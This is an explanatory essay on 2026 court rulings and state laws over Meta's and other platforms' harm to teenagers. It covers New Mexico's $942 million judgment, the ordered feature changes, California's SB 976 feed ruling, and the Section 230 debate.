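The first part was about deception. After a trial from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. Jurors had been told to count the under-18s who used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if they had been. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. This part required showing that Meta had misled people about the risks, but not that an algorithm was defective.

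In the second part, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. In his ruling of 6 August, Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

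Several of Meta's internal documents supported that conclusion:

- A 2020 presentation drew arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".
- A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.
- A 2023 presentation acknowledged that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".
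- A 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

#### Did the judge settle the scientific dispute?

Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, who analysed a 2023 survey of pupils. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Among those with symptoms of depression, he estimated the share at 26%.

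Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and also reviewed earlier research. But a single survey can't show whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first, and the large cohort studies disagree about this. Ward's figures also cover all social media, not just Meta's. Three of Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to consider the studies together with testimony from doctors and schools.

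A civil court doesn't need scientific certainty. Under New Mexico law, a cause must be a significant link to the harm, but it need not be the only explanation. Biedscheid could therefore reasonably hold Meta liable while researchers still disagree about the size of the effect.

#### Which changes he ordered

Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. An expert for the state had proposed a fifteen-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies had contributed to the harm. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million.

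He also ruled on individual features:

| Feature | Ruling for under-18s in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with exceptions for messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month in total |
| Recommending a minor's account to an unconnected adult | Prohibited |
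| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |
| Independent child safety monitor | Refused |

The time limit works out to three hours a day, about four times the average Instagram use in Meta's "milestones" for 2026, so it will affect only unusually heavy users. It would restrict the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, who spend at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, but they could switch to TikTok when they reached the limit.

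Biedscheid agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations help make the platforms hard to leave, and that recommendations can create rabbit holes, but he did not order Meta to change them, for three reasons. These features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta's competitors use the same features but were not in court, so changing only Meta's could unreasonably damage its business. He also found the state's proposals for the algorithm too vague to enforce. Instead, Meta must regularly show teenagers information about the risks and how to reset their recommendations.

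The result fits the experimental evidence poorly. Turning off autoplay clearly reduced viewing in the Netflix experiment, but turning off notifications and hiding like counts made little or no difference in the studies that tested them. Turning off notifications at night may still help some teenagers sleep, which the notification trial did not test. The ban on recommending children to unknown adults is more promising because it directly prevents the contact that causes the harm.

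Biedscheid's two decisions are also hard to reconcile. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was suing over design, not content, but then declined to order changes to the most important parts of the design because they were too close to content. The difference between the remedies may partly explain this, since a company ordered to pay for harm can choose how to prevent it, while an order about ranking would put a judge in charge of the feed. The explanation is only partial because both shields can also bar damages.

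The changes he did order apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them, according to PBS. They may take a long time to arrive, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The states' trial against Meta

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. A coalition of 29 attorneys general accused Meta of intentionally designing addictive systems despite knowing the risks. Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist, testified at this trial about "take a break" reminders. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* that some projections put the possible damages above $1 trillion, compared with Meta's market value of about $1.5 trillion.

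Such totals come from multiplying a penalty by the number of violations, so they depend heavily on what counts as a violation. At New Mexico's penalty of $5,000 per violation, $1 trillion would require 200 million violations, several times the number of teenagers in the country. A court would have to count many violations per user or apply much higher penalties. The figure is therefore a better measure of the pressure on Meta than of what it would pay.

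### State laws on feeds for minors

A legislature can apply one rule to every platform, which removes Biedscheid's objection about competitors. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning streams personalised from their past behaviour, without verifiable parental consent. By default, platforms must switch off personalisation for minors and limit their feeds to one hour a day. By 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor.

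New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, takes a similar approach. Platforms need a parent's consent to show minors an addictive feed or to send them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her office published draft rules in September 2025.

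#### Is ranking a message or a mirror?

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block SB 976 while they challenged it, arguing that putting together a teenager's feed is protected speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, according to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026). Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a platform that bans posts promoting self-harm is making a value judgement. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not to express an opinion about cats.

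The companies can reasonably reply that an editor who fills a magazine with whatever sells is still an editor, and that wanting to make money doesn't remove First Amendment protection. Ranking also involves more judgement than simply reflecting users' interests. Someone at X decided how much a reply should count compared with a like, and Facebook chose to promote "meaningful" interactions. The feed can even change what users are interested in.

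Still, a platform's decision to count a reply as ten likes conveys no message to users, who can't see it. Davila's distinction is most convincing for a feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement, and weaker for one that also promotes reliable news or posts that both political sides value. If other courts adopt the distinction, platforms might gain legal protection by building more of their own values into their rankings.

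Davila has only declined to block the law for now, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. But in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked another part of SB 976, a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a restriction on the content of speech. Biedscheid, whose court is not bound by the Ninth Circuit, imposed much the same requirement on Meta because he thought like counts had little to do with content.

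### Do the verdicts weaken protection for everyone's speech?

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, is a harsh critic of Meta but thinks the verdicts should alarm anyone who cares about free speech online. He argues that nobody would get hooked on Instagram if it kept its infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but showed only videos of paint drying. In his view, the harm must therefore come from the content, which Section 230 protects. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, likewise calls the line between design and publishing "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and its design is how it presents them.

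Masnick worries more about the effect on other online services. Search engines rank results, email providers filter spam, and even a forum that puts the newest post first has chosen an order. If all these choices can count as product design, a lawyer can rewrite almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design. Section 230 has let small sites get such suits dismissed early. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a volunteer-run forum might shut down, or delete any discussion that could get it sued, including conversations that help people with depression.

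The New Mexico Department of Justice replies that it built its case on Meta's own illegal conduct, not on content moderation. This defends the jury's deception verdict well, since a company's statements about its own safety are not someone else's content, but it defends the nuisance ruling less completely.

The paint-drying example shows that a feed needs interesting content to cause harm, but it doesn't show that design is irrelevant. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less with autoplay off, even though the same programmes were available. For any feature, a court can ask whether changing it would make a difference if the content stayed the same.

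By that test, the design argument is strongest for autoplay, notifications and time limits that are too easy to dismiss. It is weaker for rabbit holes, because ten videos about despair may harm a child in a way that ten videos about football would not, and a court would have to consider that content to hold the platform liable. Narrow design claims would also spare the small forum, which is unlikely to have autoplay or send notifications at night. But judges would have to keep the claims narrow, and the forum might still need a lawyer to get one dismissed.

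### What damages can and cannot change

Liability gives a platform a financial reason to drop a harmful feature if it expects lawsuits to cost more than the feature earns. Suppose autoplay earns a platform $500 million a year and 5,000 people sue over it. If each has a 2% chance of winning $6 million, the platform can expect to pay $600 million, a little more than one year's earnings. If the chance is 20%, the expected payout rises to $6 billion, or twelve years' earnings. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may matter more to Meta than the Los Angeles verdict because it lets thousands of claims continue.

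So far the sums are small for Meta. The $942 million in New Mexico is less than two days of its 2025 revenue, and Ortutay and Yu (2026) report that its shares fell half a percent after the August ruling. According to *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, by the blogger rawveg (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, calculated that the same judgment in all fifty states would cost Meta $150 billion. That would be about nine months' revenue, but other states have different laws and might not win.

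A company also owes damages for past harm whether or not it keeps the feature, so only the prospect of further suits gives it a reason to change. It can choose the cheapest way to avoid them, which might be to redesign the feed, add a warning, require parental consent or exclude teenagers. It might also stop studying harm, since Meta's own research became evidence against Meta. However, the trials have brought out documents and testimony that outsiders could not otherwise have seen, and regulators elsewhere can use them.

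A settlement can achieve more than a verdict because a company may agree to limits on its ranking that a judge would hesitate to impose, and several states can negotiate the same terms at once. But a company facing a trillion-dollar claim will usually find it easier to pay than to lose engagement, so the states would have to insist on changes to the feed and a way to verify them.

Damages also do little about harm that is small for each person. Someone who loses twenty minutes of sleep a night to autoplay has no claim worth a lawyer's time, even if millions of others lose as much. A state can sue on their behalf, as New Mexico did, but it then needs a court willing to order the platform to change the feature.
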